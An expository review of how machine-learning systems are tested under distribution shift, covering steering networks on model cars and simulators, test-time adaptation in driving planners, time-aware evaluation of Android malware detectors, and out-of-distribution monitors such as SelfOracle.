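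The networks failed partly because faster driving needs different steering. The car keeps moving between the camera taking a picture and the wheels turning. If that delay were a quarter of a second, the model car would travel about 18 centimetres at the slow speed and 28 at the fast one. A fast driver must therefore start turning earlier, and also steer more sharply to overcome inertia. The recorded angles reflect both habits. Networks trained on slow driving turned too late when driving fast and hit the outside wall, while those trained on fast driving cut the corner when driving slowly and hit the inside wall.

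For a network that steers from a single frame, a change in speed is concept drift, because the same image then requires a different steering angle. Slight motion blur is the only sign of speed in the image, so a monitor that checks only single images would have little to detect.

Three-frame networks have an additional problem because consecutive frames differ more when the car moves faster. To isolate this effect, the researchers skipped frames in the slow recordings, which imitates higher speed while keeping the same pictures and path. This moved the activations in the network's last hidden layer further from those for the training data, but in Roosild's version of the test, the mean steering error on recorded frames rose only from 0.071 to 0.077. The test does not show how much the larger differences between frames contributed to the crashes.

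These numbers come from one track, one kind of lighting and one trained network for each type and speed. Retraining could change the exact counts, but the difference between 0 and 20 interventions is too large for an unlucky lap to explain.

In a second experiment, the Tartu team added artificial delays to a single-frame network trained on human driving at 8.3 seconds per lap. The network could keep up with the training speed when computation took 24 or 49 milliseconds, but not when it took 74 milliseconds or more. Its fastest reliable lap took 8.5 seconds at 24 milliseconds and 12.5 seconds at 124 milliseconds.

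They then paired each training image with the steering command recorded 50 milliseconds later, so that the command would suit the moment it took effect. The network trained on these pairs kept up with the training speed even with a delay of 74 milliseconds. At the shortest delay, it drove a lap in 7.4 seconds, faster than any in the training data. The added delays also reduced the number of decisions per second, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of delay from the effect of making fewer decisions.

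For safety, teams often test a new network on a real car at reduced speed, and Tampuu's group had done so at 0.5 to 0.8 times the human driver's speed. These results show that a network can fail such a test even if it drives well at its training speed. Passing the test also does not show that the network can handle higher speeds, since both slow-trained networks drove faultlessly at the slow speed and crashed repeatedly at the fast one.

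### Whether recorded errors reveal failures on the road

Early tests of steering networks relied on altered recorded images. *DeepXplore* searched for changes to an image that made several networks trained for the same task disagree, so it needed no new labels. *DeepTest* applied changes such as blur, fog and rain, and counted an error if the predicted angle shifted too far even though the road was the same. Both exposed many faulty predictions. But Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) argue in *Mind the Gap!* that errors on isolated images are weak evidence of whether a car would fail, because a later prediction may correct an error or add to it.

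In a 2020 study, later extended in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Haq and colleagues compared offline testing on recorded images with online testing, in which the network drives. They generated 50 random scenarios in a simulator and had two steering networks drive them. A network failed the online test if the car strayed more than about 1.5 metres from the lane centre. It failed the offline test if its steering angles differed from those of the simulator's autopilot by more than 2.5 degrees on average. The car strayed too far in most scenarios, and in many of these the average steering error was still acceptable. The researchers concluded that offline testing is too optimistic because it misses how errors accumulate.

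Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, dispute this conclusion. They argue that the autopilot follows a different path from the network, so its steering angles belong to different images. An average over a whole scenario can also hide large errors just before the car leaves the road. They therefore examined only the frames leading up to each failure, and took the correct angle for each frame from the most similar-looking image in the training data. With these changes, large steering errors matched most failures, both in a simulator and on a small physical car, with few false alarms.

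The two results are compatible. The replication shows that testers can see the errors if they look at the right frames, but those frames come from a car that was already driving itself off the road, and a recording of a competent human driver does not contain them. Recorded images are therefore much more useful for finding out why a closed-loop run failed than for predicting that one will fail.

The method for finding correct angles can fail when the training data contain few off-centre views. The most similar training image may then show a centred car, and the angle recorded with that image won't include the steering needed to return to the lane.

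### From a simulator to a physical car

Most closed-loop tests take place in simulators, where a crash does no damage. For *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco and colleagues checked such results against a physical car at one-sixteenth scale. They reproduced the car's 11-metre track in a simulator and matched the camera and steering range. They trained three steering networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, separately for each environment. All six trained networks then drove 50 laps without leaving the track.

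In these normal laps, the distribution of steering angles did not differ significantly between the two environments, but the distribution of the cars' positions on the track did. The physical car followed a less smooth path with more frequent corrections. The researchers suggest noisier images and the delay between a command and the car's mechanical response as possible causes.

They then corrupted the camera images in real time as the cars drove, using 19 kinds of corruption at five severity levels. They also tried adversarial perturbations, patterns calculated from the network itself to push its steering to one side. Added up over the three networks, the published counts are:

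| Change to the images | Laps in each environment | Failed in simulator | Failed on physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 45 | 43 |
| Blur | 75 | 54 | 62 |
| Weather effects | 60 | 56 | 53 |
| Brightness, contrast or saturation | 45 | 27 | 38 |
| Reduced resolution or distortion | 45 | 15 | 10 |
| All corruptions | 285 | 197 | 206 |
| Adversarial perturbations | 36 | 32 | 22 |

The overall failure rates under corruption were close, at 69% in the simulator and 72% on the physical car, but the physical failures were more serious. The physical car left the track without recovering on 191 laps, compared with 152 in the simulator. Despite the similar overall rates, the simulator underestimated the danger of changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, and overestimated the danger of adversarial perturbations.

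Each combination of network, corruption and severity ran for only one lap per environment, so small differences such as 45 against 43 mean little. The weather effects were synthetic in both environments, so they changed the camera image but did not make the track slippery.

Epoch failed 72 of its 95 corrupted laps on the physical car, while the network of the same name in Zhang and colleagues' study lost only about two points of accuracy on corrupted Udacity images. The figures are not directly comparable because the training data and corruptions differ, but the contrast is unsurprising, since a lap contains at least 165 frames and a short run of bad predictions is enough to take the car off the track.

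### Loss and recovery in current end-to-end planners

Current end-to-end systems usually plan a path for the next few seconds instead of predicting a single steering angle, and a separate controller turns the path into steering and speed commands. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance such planners lose under distribution shift and how much they regain through test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model during use without new labels.

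Going by the published parameter counts, the method updates on average only about 0.01% of a planner's parameters, which are the scales and offsets in some of its normalisation layers. The updates aim to make the planner's judgements about its surroundings more confident and to reduce the gap between the position it predicted for the car a moment ago and the car's current position. The method discards any update that fails to reduce this gap.

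Most of the results come from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. There the error is the distance between the planned position and the human driver's actual position, averaged over the next one, two and three seconds. Under the strongest level of image noise, the error of a planner called UniAD rose from 0.94 to 1.38 metres, and adaptation brought it down to 1.25. The share of its plans that would have hit something rose from 0.29% to 0.95%, then fell to 0.72%. The recovery rate expresses such gains as a share of the loss:

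recovery = (error under shift − error after adaptation) / (error under shift − error on clean images)

Across six planners, the average recovery was 36.4% for position error and 30.0% for collisions. The position-error average is inflated by one planner that recovered 94.8% of its loss but had lost only about 2 centimetres. The other five planners averaged 24.7%.

A natural shift also caused a large loss of accuracy. Fang and his co-authors trained a planner called SparseDrive only on drives from Boston and tested it in three districts of Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Its position error rose from 0.61 metres in Boston to between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in Singapore. Adaptation recovered between 9.9% and 35.6% of the lost accuracy.

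These tests still use recorded images, and the recordings may favour the adaptation method. In nuScenes, a human drives the car, so comparing the car's observed motion with the planner's earlier prediction in effect compares the planner with a good driver. In a closed loop, the car follows the planner's own path. If it follows a bad path accurately, the gap between predicted and observed motion is small, so the method changes little.

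The closed-loop results are therefore more informative. Fang and colleagues ran five other planners on ten routes of Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark, again under the strongest image noise. The benchmark's driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions.

| Planner | Driving score: clean / noisy / adapted | Routes with a collision, of 10: clean / noisy / adapted |
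|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 55.3 / 38.7 / 43.7 | 5 / 7 / 7 |
| TCP-traj | 54.6 / 52.1 / 56.0 | 6 / 7 / 6 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6 / 40.6 / 45.3 | 2 / 8 / 8 |
| TransFuser++ | 73.4 / 50.0 / 59.3 | 3 / 7 / 4 |
| SimLingo | 89.0 / 68.6 / 74.2 | 2 / 4 / 3 |

The average score fell from 71 on clean runs to 50 on noisy ones, and adaptation raised it to about 56, recovering roughly 27% of the loss. The planners collided on 18 of the 50 clean runs, 33 of the noisy runs and 28 of the adapted runs, which is still more than half.

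Even this recovery may be overstated, because where the researchers tried several configurations of the method, they reported the one with the best adapted score. Each planner drove only ten routes, so a difference of one or two collisions can easily be chance. SparseDriveV2 had the second-best score on clean images but the most collisions under noise, so a good clean score is not enough to judge a planner by.

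As with small steering networks, a planner's good score on recorded images does not establish that it drives safely. The nuScenes scores come from recordings of a human driving, in which other road users cannot react if the planner chooses a different path. None of the five planners in the closed-loop table is among the six tested on image noise in nuScenes, so the study does not show whether a planner's performance loss on recorded data predicts its loss in closed-loop driving.

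The findings on speed apply only partly to models that plan a path. Tampuu and colleagues expect planned paths to vary less with speed than steering angles do, because the controller deals with inertia and the wheels' delayed response. But a planner that uses several consecutive frames will still receive unfamiliar sequences at a new speed, and its plan can still be out of date by the time the car acts on it. Adapting UniAD takes about 47 milliseconds per frame. If the update has to finish before the next plan, it delays that plan by the same amount, and a car at 100 km/h travels about 1.3 metres in that time.

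The model cars' failure rates do not apply to a planner, because the cars drove alone on short tracks at walking pace and a planner must also deal with traffic. A planner's failure rate has to be measured in closed-loop runs on the roads where it will drive, at the speeds and in the conditions expected there.

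## Measuring how malware detectors decay over time

A malware detector doesn't need a closed-loop test, because its verdict on one app does not determine which app it classifies next. Testers can use stored apps if they keep them in the order in which they appeared, but many published tests did not preserve that order. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argue in *TESSERACT* that this is one reason published F1 scores reached 0.99 and malware detection looked like a solved problem.

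### How a random split leaks the future

Researchers commonly test detectors with ten-fold cross-validation. They divide a collection of apps at random into ten parts, train the detector on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been the test set. If the apps date from 2014 to 2016, a detector tested on an app from early 2014 has already trained on apps from 2016.

Malware comes in families, groups of related programs that often share code. A random split usually puts at least one member of each family in the training set, so the detector can recognise the others by their resemblance to it. After deployment, the detector encounters the first members of a new family before anyone has labelled an example.

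Pendlebury and colleagues measured the effect on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. The original Drebin detector had an F1 score of 0.91 in cross-validation, but only 0.58 when trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years. MaMaDroid, a detector that models which functions call one another, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. Leakage explains only part of the gap, because in cross-validation a detector also trains on nine tenths of the collection instead of a single year. Cross-validation is still useful for estimating how well a detector would do if nothing changed.

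The list of features can also leak information from the future. If researchers build their vocabulary of strings from apps of all years, the detector's input has entries for function calls that did not exist when its training apps came out. *McNdroid* avoids this by building its vocabulary only from 2013 training apps.

### The three TESSERACT rules

Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for a realistic test, and their software, also called TESSERACT, enforces them. First, every training app must be older than every test app:

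time(training app) < time(test app), for every such pair

Second, the malicious and benign apps in each test period, such as a month, must come from that same period. If the benign apps are newer, a detector can separate the classes by function calls that Android introduced in between, and learn little about what makes an app malicious. Breaking this rule can bias results in either direction. It raised Drebin's F1 score from 0.58 to 0.77 in the 2018 study, but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.30 in an extended version with apps up to 2018, also titled *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024).

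The third rule is that the share of malware in the test set should be close to the share in the real world. A detector with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2% shows why. Among 1,000 apps, half of them malicious, it catches 400, misses 100 and wrongly flags 10. With TP for malware caught, FP for benign apps flagged and FN for malware missed,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 800 / 910 = 0.88

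If only 100 of the 1,000 apps are malicious, the same detector catches 80, misses 20 and wrongly flags 18, so its F1 score is 160/198, or 0.81. At 1.3% malware, the score is 0.48, even though the detector's error rates are the same in all three cases.

The real share of malware among Android apps is uncertain. Pendlebury and colleagues found estimates from 6% to 18.8% and settled on 10%. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) keep that figure for consistency in *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT* but warn that it may be out of date.

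The rule applies only to the test set, and developers may choose a different share of malware for training. Kan and colleagues discarded benign training apps until 55% of the remaining apps were malicious, up from about 10%. This raised Drebin's average recall over the first two test years from 0.49 to 0.69 but lowered its average precision from 0.85 to 0.61. Its F1 score rose only from 0.61 to 0.64, so the main effect was less missed malware and more false alarms.

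### Area under time

A time-ordered test gives one score per period, usually a month. To compare detectors, Pendlebury and colleagues summarise the scores as the area under time (AUT), the area under the curve that joins them, divided by its length. For N periods with scores f₁ to f_N,

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ (f_k + f_{k+1}) / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1

Suppose a detector's F1 scores in four successive periods are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. The averages of neighbouring scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.45, so the AUT is 1.85/3, or about 0.62. This differs slightly from the plain average, 0.625, because the AUT gives the first and last scores half as much weight as the others.

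Despite its purpose, the AUT measures a detector's average level and not its rate of decay. A detector with a steady F1 score of 0.62 has the same AUT as the one in the example, and so does one that improves from 0.4 to 0.9. Each month also counts equally, however few apps it contains. The monthly scores therefore belong next to the AUT, or at least its values over shorter windows. Kan and colleagues give such values for two detectors trained on apps from 2014:

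| Months after training | AUT of F1, Drebin | AUT of F1, DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 13–24 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 25–36 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 37–48 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| All 48 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

In ten-fold cross-validation, the same detectors scored 0.85 and 0.84. The 48-month figures don't show that most of the decline came in the first two years. The two detectors were almost equally robust over 48 months, although the 2018 study had found the neural network clearly more robust than the linear detector over 24 months, at 0.64 against 0.58.

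Most of Drebin's errors were missed malware. Over the four years, it missed 13,251 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 3,201 benign ones. The number of false alarms rose over time, from 596 in the first two years to 2,605 in the last two.

### Two corpora that follow the rules and disagree

Drebin's malware was collected from 2010 to 2012, too short a period to measure long-term decay. Most later corpora draw at least partly on AndroZoo, the app archive that Zhang and colleagues also used. AndroZoo crawls Google Play and other app markets and submits the apps it finds to VirusTotal's antivirus scanners. It has grown to more than 25 million apps.

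| Corpus | Apps | Years | Scanners needed to call an app malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| APIGraph | 320,001 | 2012–2018 | 15 |
| Transcendent | 259,230 | 2014–2018 | 4 |
| LAMDA | 1,008,381 | 2013–2025 | 4 |
| McNdroid | 858,859 | 2013–2025, without 2015 | 4 |

APIGraph and Transcendent both satisfy the three TESSERACT rules. For each pair of consecutive years from 2014 to 2018, Chow and colleagues trained five detectors on the first year of each corpus and tested them on the second. DeepDrebin's average AUT was 0.89 on APIGraph but 0.68 on Transcendent. The other four detectors also did worse on Transcendent, by 0.16 to 0.19. Since the years and detectors were the same, the difference must come from how the corpora were built.

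The clearest cause is the choice of app market. Almost all of APIGraph's benign apps are available on Google Play, whereas 82% of its malware appears in VirusShare, a malware collection. To see what this does, Chow and colleagues assembled new sets from AndroZoo, with 20,000 training apps and 5,000 test apps, 10% of them malicious in the main test sets. They ignored dates in this experiment. These are DeepDrebin's F1 scores:

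| Training apps | Test apps | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All from Google Play | All from Google Play | 0.788 |
| All from Google Play | All from other markets | 0.247 |
| Benign from Google Play, malware from other markets | Same arrangement | 0.904 |
| Benign from Google Play, malware from other markets | Arrangement reversed | 0.067 |

The last two rows show that the detector had mostly learned to recognise which market an app came from. It scored very well when the link between market and maliciousness held, but when that link was reversed, it scored worse than a program that flags every app, which would score 0.18. Chow and colleagues recommend taking malicious and benign apps from the same market and reporting results for each market separately.

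### Uncertain dates and lucky years

The first TESSERACT rule depends on accurate dates for the apps. Transcendent uses the date an app's code file was last modified, as recorded inside the package, while APIGraph uses the date someone first submitted the app to VirusTotal. Chow and colleagues found little difference between these two dates for most apps, but both can be much earlier than the date AndroZoo's crawler found the app in a market.

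A test that dates apps by when they were built counts an app built in 2016 as a 2016 app, even if it did not reach a market until 2018. The app may then enter the training set two years before a real scanner could have found it on that market. Late arrivals also change which apps an archive holds for earlier years. When Chow and colleagues repeated Transcendent's sampling in 2025, they got a different mix of malware families for the same years, because AndroZoo had since added more malware with old build dates.

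They then sorted Transcendent's apps by crawl date, trained the detectors on apps from 2016 and tested them on the next two years. All five detectors' scores had stayed stable with build dates, but with crawl dates they decayed more through 2017 and early 2018, so build dates can hide drift. Crawl dates are also imperfect, because about half of Transcendent's malware comes from outside Google Play, and the crawler may have found those apps long after they were published. On Google Play, the median delay is only five days.

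How detectors compare also depends on the training year. When tested on the year after training, DeepDrebin's AUT on Transcendent was 0.66, 0.72, 0.52 and 0.82 for training years 2014 to 2017, and Drebin's was 0.69, 0.67, 0.79 and 0.64. Testing only the 2016 split would make Drebin look far better, while testing only the 2017 split would favor DeepDrebin by a wide margin.

Chow and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation of the AUT over successive training years. On Transcendent, Drebin has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.06, while DeepDrebin has 0.68 and 0.11. The 0.02 difference in means, which they read as a slight advantage for Drebin, could easily be chance with only four splits and so much variation between them. The standard deviations are more informative because they show that DeepDrebin's performance depended more on the year.

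The number of apps limits how precisely a test can measure monthly changes. For a month with 200,000 apps, Chow and colleagues' sampling formula gives a sample size of 7,111, which is enough to estimate a share of all apps to within 1.5 percentage points with 99% confidence. But if 10% of the sampled apps are malicious, recall is estimated from only about 711 apps, and a recall near 50% has a margin of error of almost 5 points. Transcendent has an average of 439 malicious apps per month, so small monthly changes in its recall could be sampling error.

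Chow and colleagues also built a corpus that follows their advice, with 159,839 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023, dated by publication. DeepDrebin's AUT was 0.58 when it trained on 2021 and 0.36 when it trained on 2022. The best of the five detectors averaged only 0.59. These results show that detectors can perform badly within a year of training even in a carefully designed test. The lower scores do not measure exactly how much the older corpora inflated detectors' scores, because the apps in the new corpus are also from different years.

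### From antivirus votes to labels

All the corpora in the table above label apps by how many antivirus scanners flag them. Most use LAMDA's rule, under which an app is benign if no scanner flags it and malicious if at least four do. Researchers discard apps flagged by one to three scanners, which made up about 13% of AndroZoo when Pendlebury and colleagues wrote.

Discarding these apps makes the labels more reliable but the test easier, because apps the scanners disagree on are probably among the hardest to classify. It can also distort the measured drift, because antivirus companies need time to recognise new malware. If a corpus uses early verdicts, some new malicious apps get too few votes and are discarded, leaving those that scanners recognised quickly. The detector may then seem better at detecting new malware than it is.

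New malware without any votes causes a different error, because it enters the corpus labeled as benign. Flagging it then counts as a false positive, and missing it counts as a correct answer. *AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 8,172 malicious apps from security analysts' reports, and some members of a family called Gigabud had no votes in the VirusTotal results it used. Some members of another family, Necro, had only three, so the usual rule would discard them.

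Pendlebury and colleagues cite earlier research that found verdicts tend to settle after about a year, so they ended their collection in December 2016. McNdroid, published in May 2026, includes apps from 2025. Some of these were less than a year old at publication, so the newest labels are less certain than the older ones.

A higher threshold does not solve the problem. Chow and colleagues compared thresholds of 4 and 15 votes and found little direct effect on the mix of malware families. But the 15-vote threshold selected disproportionately more malware from particular sources, especially VirusShare, which brought back the market bias. It also kept only 14% of the AndroZoo apps that have at least one vote, compared with 44% for the 4-vote threshold.

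Family names are less reliable than the verdict that an app is malicious. Scanners use different names for the same family, so researchers use software to reconcile them. Bai and colleagues compared two such tools, AVClass2 and ClarAVy, with analysts' reports. For 25% of the apps that both tools assigned to a family, the tools agreed with each other but contradicted the reports. About 19% of the family labels in Drebin, an established corpus, changed in a later scan. The analysts' reports can be wrong too, but there is enough disagreement to make any count of "new families" approximate.

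### McNdroid's test from 2013 to 2025

McNdroid describes each of its 858,859 apps with three sets of features. The 2,390 static features record items in the manifest and code, much as Drebin does. Another 17,483 features record what the app did in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), such as the files it opened and the network addresses it contacted. The remaining 2,793 features come from the graph of which functions call which others.

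The team started with about 1.5 million apps and kept only those for which all three feature extractions succeeded. This makes comparisons between the kinds of features fair, but it may remove malware that resists analysis, which would make the test easier than real use.

All detectors trained on apps from 2013 and received no further training. The team tested them on apps from 2014, from 2016 and 2017 (the "near" period), and from 2018 to 2025 (the "far" period). It calls the 2014 set in-distribution, although those apps are already newer than the training data. One of the best detectors was LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Its scores, in percent, were:

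| Features | F1: 2014 / near / far | AUROC: 2014 / near / far |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 91.6 / 40.3 / 35.7 | 98.4 / 82.3 / 84.0 |
| Sandbox behaviour | 85.2 / 34.7 / 25.3 | 94.0 / 74.5 / 65.1 |
| Function-call graph | 91.5 / 32.6 / 29.8 | 98.1 / 81.5 / 76.4 |
| Best combination | 92.6 / 39.7 / 47.9 | 98.7 / 78.9 / 79.1 |

Combining features helped LightGBM in the far period but not in the near one. The last row somewhat overstates performance because the team chose the best combination for each period after seeing the test results.

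The averages also hide large differences between years. LightGBM on static features has a near F1 score of 40.3, with a standard deviation of 31.8 over training runs and years. The near period has only two years, so the score must have been around 70 in one and around 10 in the other, unless repeated runs gave very different results.

The low year was probably 2017 because the malware changed most then. Three advertising families, dowgin, airpush and kuguo, made up 46% of the malware in 2013 and 52% in 2014. Their share was still 28% in 2016, but it fell to 6% in 2017 and never recovered. Meanwhile, a family called dnotua grew from 2 apps in 2013 to 3,547 in 2017, or 18% of that year's malware. The detector's high score for 2014 thus came in a year when half the malware belonged to families that were well represented in its training data.

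### Why F1 fell further than the AUROC

From 2014 to the near period, LightGBM's F1 score on static features fell by 51 points and its AUROC fell by 16, from 98.4% to 82.3%. The two measures have different scales, and the fall in AUROC is more serious than it looks, because the share of pairs in which a random benign app scores above a random malicious one rose from 1.6% to 17.7%, about eleven times as high.

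Unlike the AUROC, F1 depends on the cut-off, which is the malware probability at which the detector flags an app. A cut-off that suited 2013 may be too high for later malware.

Comparing LightGBM with a program that flags every app confirms that the cut-off was part of the problem. If a fraction p of apps is malicious, such a program has an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p). McNdroid's malware shares were 43.7% in 2016 and 28.9% in 2017, so the program would average about 53% over those years, compared with LightGBM's 40.3%. In the far period, it would average about 46%, compared with 35.7%. Flagging every app is equivalent to using LightGBM with a cut-off of zero, so a lower cut-off would have raised LightGBM's F1 score in at least some years. A cut-off of zero would be impractical, and finding a useful one would require recent labelled apps.

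The share of malware among the apps also affects F1, though not the AUROC. This share was 39.7% in the training year and similar in the near period, so it cannot explain the first large fall. In the far period, it ranged from 62% in 2020 to 1.3% in 2025. A detector with a constant 80% recall and 2% false positive rate would have an F1 score of about 0.87 on the 2014 apps and an average of about 0.77 over the far years. It would therefore lose 10 points with no change in its error rates, while LightGBM lost 56.

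McNdroid's malware shares do not follow the third TESSERACT rule, and the fall in malicious apps from 44,133 in 2022 to 760 in 2024 may not reflect the real world. AndroZoo's maintainers told Chow and colleagues that the archive's crawler for markets other than Google Play had stopped working after a software change, which affected data from 2021 to 2023. Those markets supply much of the archive's malware, so the gap may have contributed to the fall. Recall and the false positive rate are safer than F1 for comparing years.

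The test is also severe because the detector is never updated. By 2025, it is classifying apps twelve years newer than its training data, and its vocabulary lacks function calls introduced since 2013. Scanner companies can retrain their detectors. McNdroid retrained one every month with 400 new labels, and it reached a far F1 score of 70.5% on static features. The frozen test helps measure how much the apps have changed, but it does not predict how a maintained scanner would perform.

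### Measuring change in the features

Researchers don't need a detector to measure how much apps have changed. *McNdroid* uses the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare each feature's distribution in a later year with its distribution in 2013, then averages the statistic over all features of the same kind. If a permission appears in 20% of apps in 2013 and 35% in 2025, the statistic is the difference, 0.15.

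The average can miss a large change in a few decisive features when thousands of others stay the same. It also misses new combinations of familiar features, because it treats each feature separately, and it excludes strings outside the 2013 vocabulary.

A change in the malware share can also look like a change in the apps themselves. Suppose 60% of malicious apps and 10% of benign apps have a feature every year. In McNdroid, malware makes up 39.7% of the apps from 2013, so about 30% of all apps that year would have the feature. Malware makes up only 1.3% of the apps from 2025, so about 11% would have it. The statistic would then be 0.19, although neither malicious nor benign apps had changed.

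*McNdroid* therefore also measures change separately within each class, with a quantity called the Jeffreys divergence. For a feature present in a share p of apps in one year and q in another, it is

J = (p − q) × ln[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))]

Jeffreys divergence gives more weight than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to changes in features that were initially rare. For example, the divergence is 0.25 when a feature's frequency rises from 1% to 11%, but 0.08 when it rises from 10% to 20%. By this measure, benign apps changed more than malicious ones, especially in their function-call graphs. *McNdroid* suggests that this is because developers adopted new Android functions and software frameworks.

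Features can change more without causing more errors. In Kan and colleagues' test on apps from 2015 to 2018, missed malware outnumbered false alarms four to one. Chow and colleagues also cite earlier research that found benign apps contributed little to the drift in that corpus.

In recent years, changes in benign apps seem to cause errors. *McNdroid* trained one detector on each of three kinds of feature and recorded how often one disagreed with the other two. In 2024 and 2025, the sandbox detector disagreed with the others on about 30% of apps. Only 1.3% to 1.4% of those apps were malicious. The rest were benign, so at least one detector raised a false alarm on each of them.

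### New families and changes within old ones

A detector can miss more malware because new families appear or because known families change. To measure the first effect, Chow and colleagues use family overlap, the share of malicious test apps whose family also occurs in the training set. In the Transcendent dataset, the overlap with apps from 2014 fell steadily from 2015 to 2018 as new families replaced old ones. In the APIGraph dataset, the overlap showed no clear trend, which may be another reason detectors did better there.

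Overall recall is the average of recall on known and new families, weighted by their shares:

recall = overlap × recall on known families + (1 − overlap) × recall on new families

Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware from known families and 40% from new ones. If the share of malware from known families falls from 90% to 50%, the detector's overall recall falls from 85% to 65%, even though its recall on each group is unchanged. If its recall on known families also falls, those families have probably changed.

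GodFather, which steals banking details, is an example of a malware family that has changed over time. *McNdroid* cites a security company's account of recent versions, which run the victim's real banking app inside an environment the attacker controls and intercept what the victim types. Earlier banking malware more often placed a fake screen over the real app. A detector that learned the signs of fake screens might miss the newer versions.

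This separation is hard to make with McNdroid's own family data. It lists 261 new families in 2019. But the share of malicious apps that were singletons, the only member of their family that year, was 4% in 2013 and 63% in 2020. Many of the later singletons may be isolated programs, but others may belong to larger families that the naming software failed to group. Given the naming errors that Bai and colleagues found, a fall in overlap could be partly due to less accurate naming.

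The graph-based benchmark from Tran and colleagues avoids some of these difficulties by controlling which groups of malware appear in the test. It starts from MalNet-Tiny, a set of function-call graphs in five classes, on which the best models reach more than 94% accuracy. One new test set keeps the same broad classes but changes the group within each malicious class, for example by taking adware from the group startapp instead of airpush. (Tran and colleagues call the broad class a "family" and the group a "type", whereas in the other corpora airpush is a family.) A second test set uses broad classes absent from MalNet-Tiny.

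Accuracy fell by up to 45% on unfamiliar variants. This supports the view that new groups of malware can sharply reduce accuracy even when the test apps aren't deliberately drawn from a different period. The figure is not comparable with McNdroid's because the models had to choose among five classes, so labelling an adware app as a trojan counts as an error even though a scanner would still have flagged the app. Tran and colleagues also wanted to build a test set for change over time, but found too few apps in the original classes.

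LAMDA is much closer to McNdroid, covering the same period and using the same voting rule. It has only static features, so it cannot be used to test whether sandbox behaviour or function-call graphs change in the same way. Detectors do badly over the long term on both corpora, but the two share an archive and some authors, so these results do not independently confirm each other.

*CITADEL* compares LAMDA with APIGraph using a detector that keeps learning from new labels. The detector's F1 score was 92.4% on APIGraph, which covers seven years, but 43% on LAMDA, which covers twelve. *CITADEL* attributes the difference to LAMDA's longer time span, which is probably part of the explanation. But APIGraph also takes its malicious and benign apps from different sources, a practice that made detectors look better in Chow and colleagues' experiments. Isolating the effect of time would require testing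 the detector on different time spans within one corpus, with the markets and the malware share held constant.

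## Detecting unfamiliar camera images

The tests in the previous sections measure a model's accuracy on inputs whose correct answers are known. Those answers are not available on the road, so a car's monitor has to compute an OOD score from each camera image as it arrives. The four main families of score measure how badly a network reproduces the image, how rare the image's features are, how far those features lie from stored ones, and how much several steering predictions for the image disagree.

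### Reconstruction error and SelfOracle

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. The code is too small to hold every pixel, so the network has to rely on patterns that recur in its training images. The OOD score is the average squared difference between the image x and its reconstruction x′, over width W, height H and C colour channels:

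s(x) = 1/(W × H × C) × Σ (x − x′)², over all pixels and channels

The method assumes that a network trained on sunny roads will rebuild sunny roads well and everything else badly.

Stocco, Calzana and colleagues used this idea to build SelfOracle, a monitor that predicts a steering network's failures during driving. They knew of no earlier monitor that did this. They recorded 124,638 images of normal driving on three simulated tracks and trained several autoencoders on them. They then fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to each autoencoder's errors on these images, and set the threshold at the value that a chosen share of normal errors should exceed. In their published example, the curve has shape 15 and rate 392, which gives an average error of 15/392, or 0.038, and a 1% threshold of about 0.065. While the car drives, SelfOracle compares the average of the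 most recent errors with the threshold, so that one odd frame doesn't set off an alarm.

To evaluate the monitor, the researchers cut the recordings into windows of 30 frames, about three seconds each. A prediction counted as correct if the alarm came in a window that ended 50 frames, or more than four seconds, before the car crashed or left the road. The table gives the results for thresholds meant to produce false alarm rates of 5% and 1%.

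| Monitor | AUROC | Failures predicted: 5% / 1% threshold | False alarms in normal driving: 5% / 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.924 | 77.0% / 55.9% | 4.6% / 0.2% |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.907 | 72.4% / 59.7% | 5.2% / 0.2% |
| Deep autoencoder | 0.911 | 55.9% / 11.0% | 4.5% / 0.9% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.864 | 3.6% / 0% | 2.2% / 0% |
| Sequence predictor (LSTM) | 0.915 | 9.8% / 3.5% | 0% / 0% |
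| DeepRoad (distance-based) | 0.799 | 32.7% / 20.9% | 5.4% / 4.0% |

The variational autoencoder, which encodes each image as a probability distribution instead of a fixed code, predicted the most failures (77%) at the 5% threshold. The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a false alarm rate of 1%, but at the 1% threshold the variational autoencoder predicted only 56% of failures, slightly fewer than the simple autoencoder.

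Two of the monitors ranked the windows well but predicted almost nothing. The LSTM, which predicts the current frame from earlier ones, never raised a false alarm in normal driving, even at the 5% threshold, so its threshold was evidently too high. The convolutional autoencoder may rebuild edges and textures well even in images unlike its training data, so that its error rises too little.

In the runs with changed weather or light, only 28% of the variational autoencoder's alarms at the 5% threshold came before a failure. Many of the other alarms were probably correct in flagging unfamiliar weather, but the car drove through it without failing.

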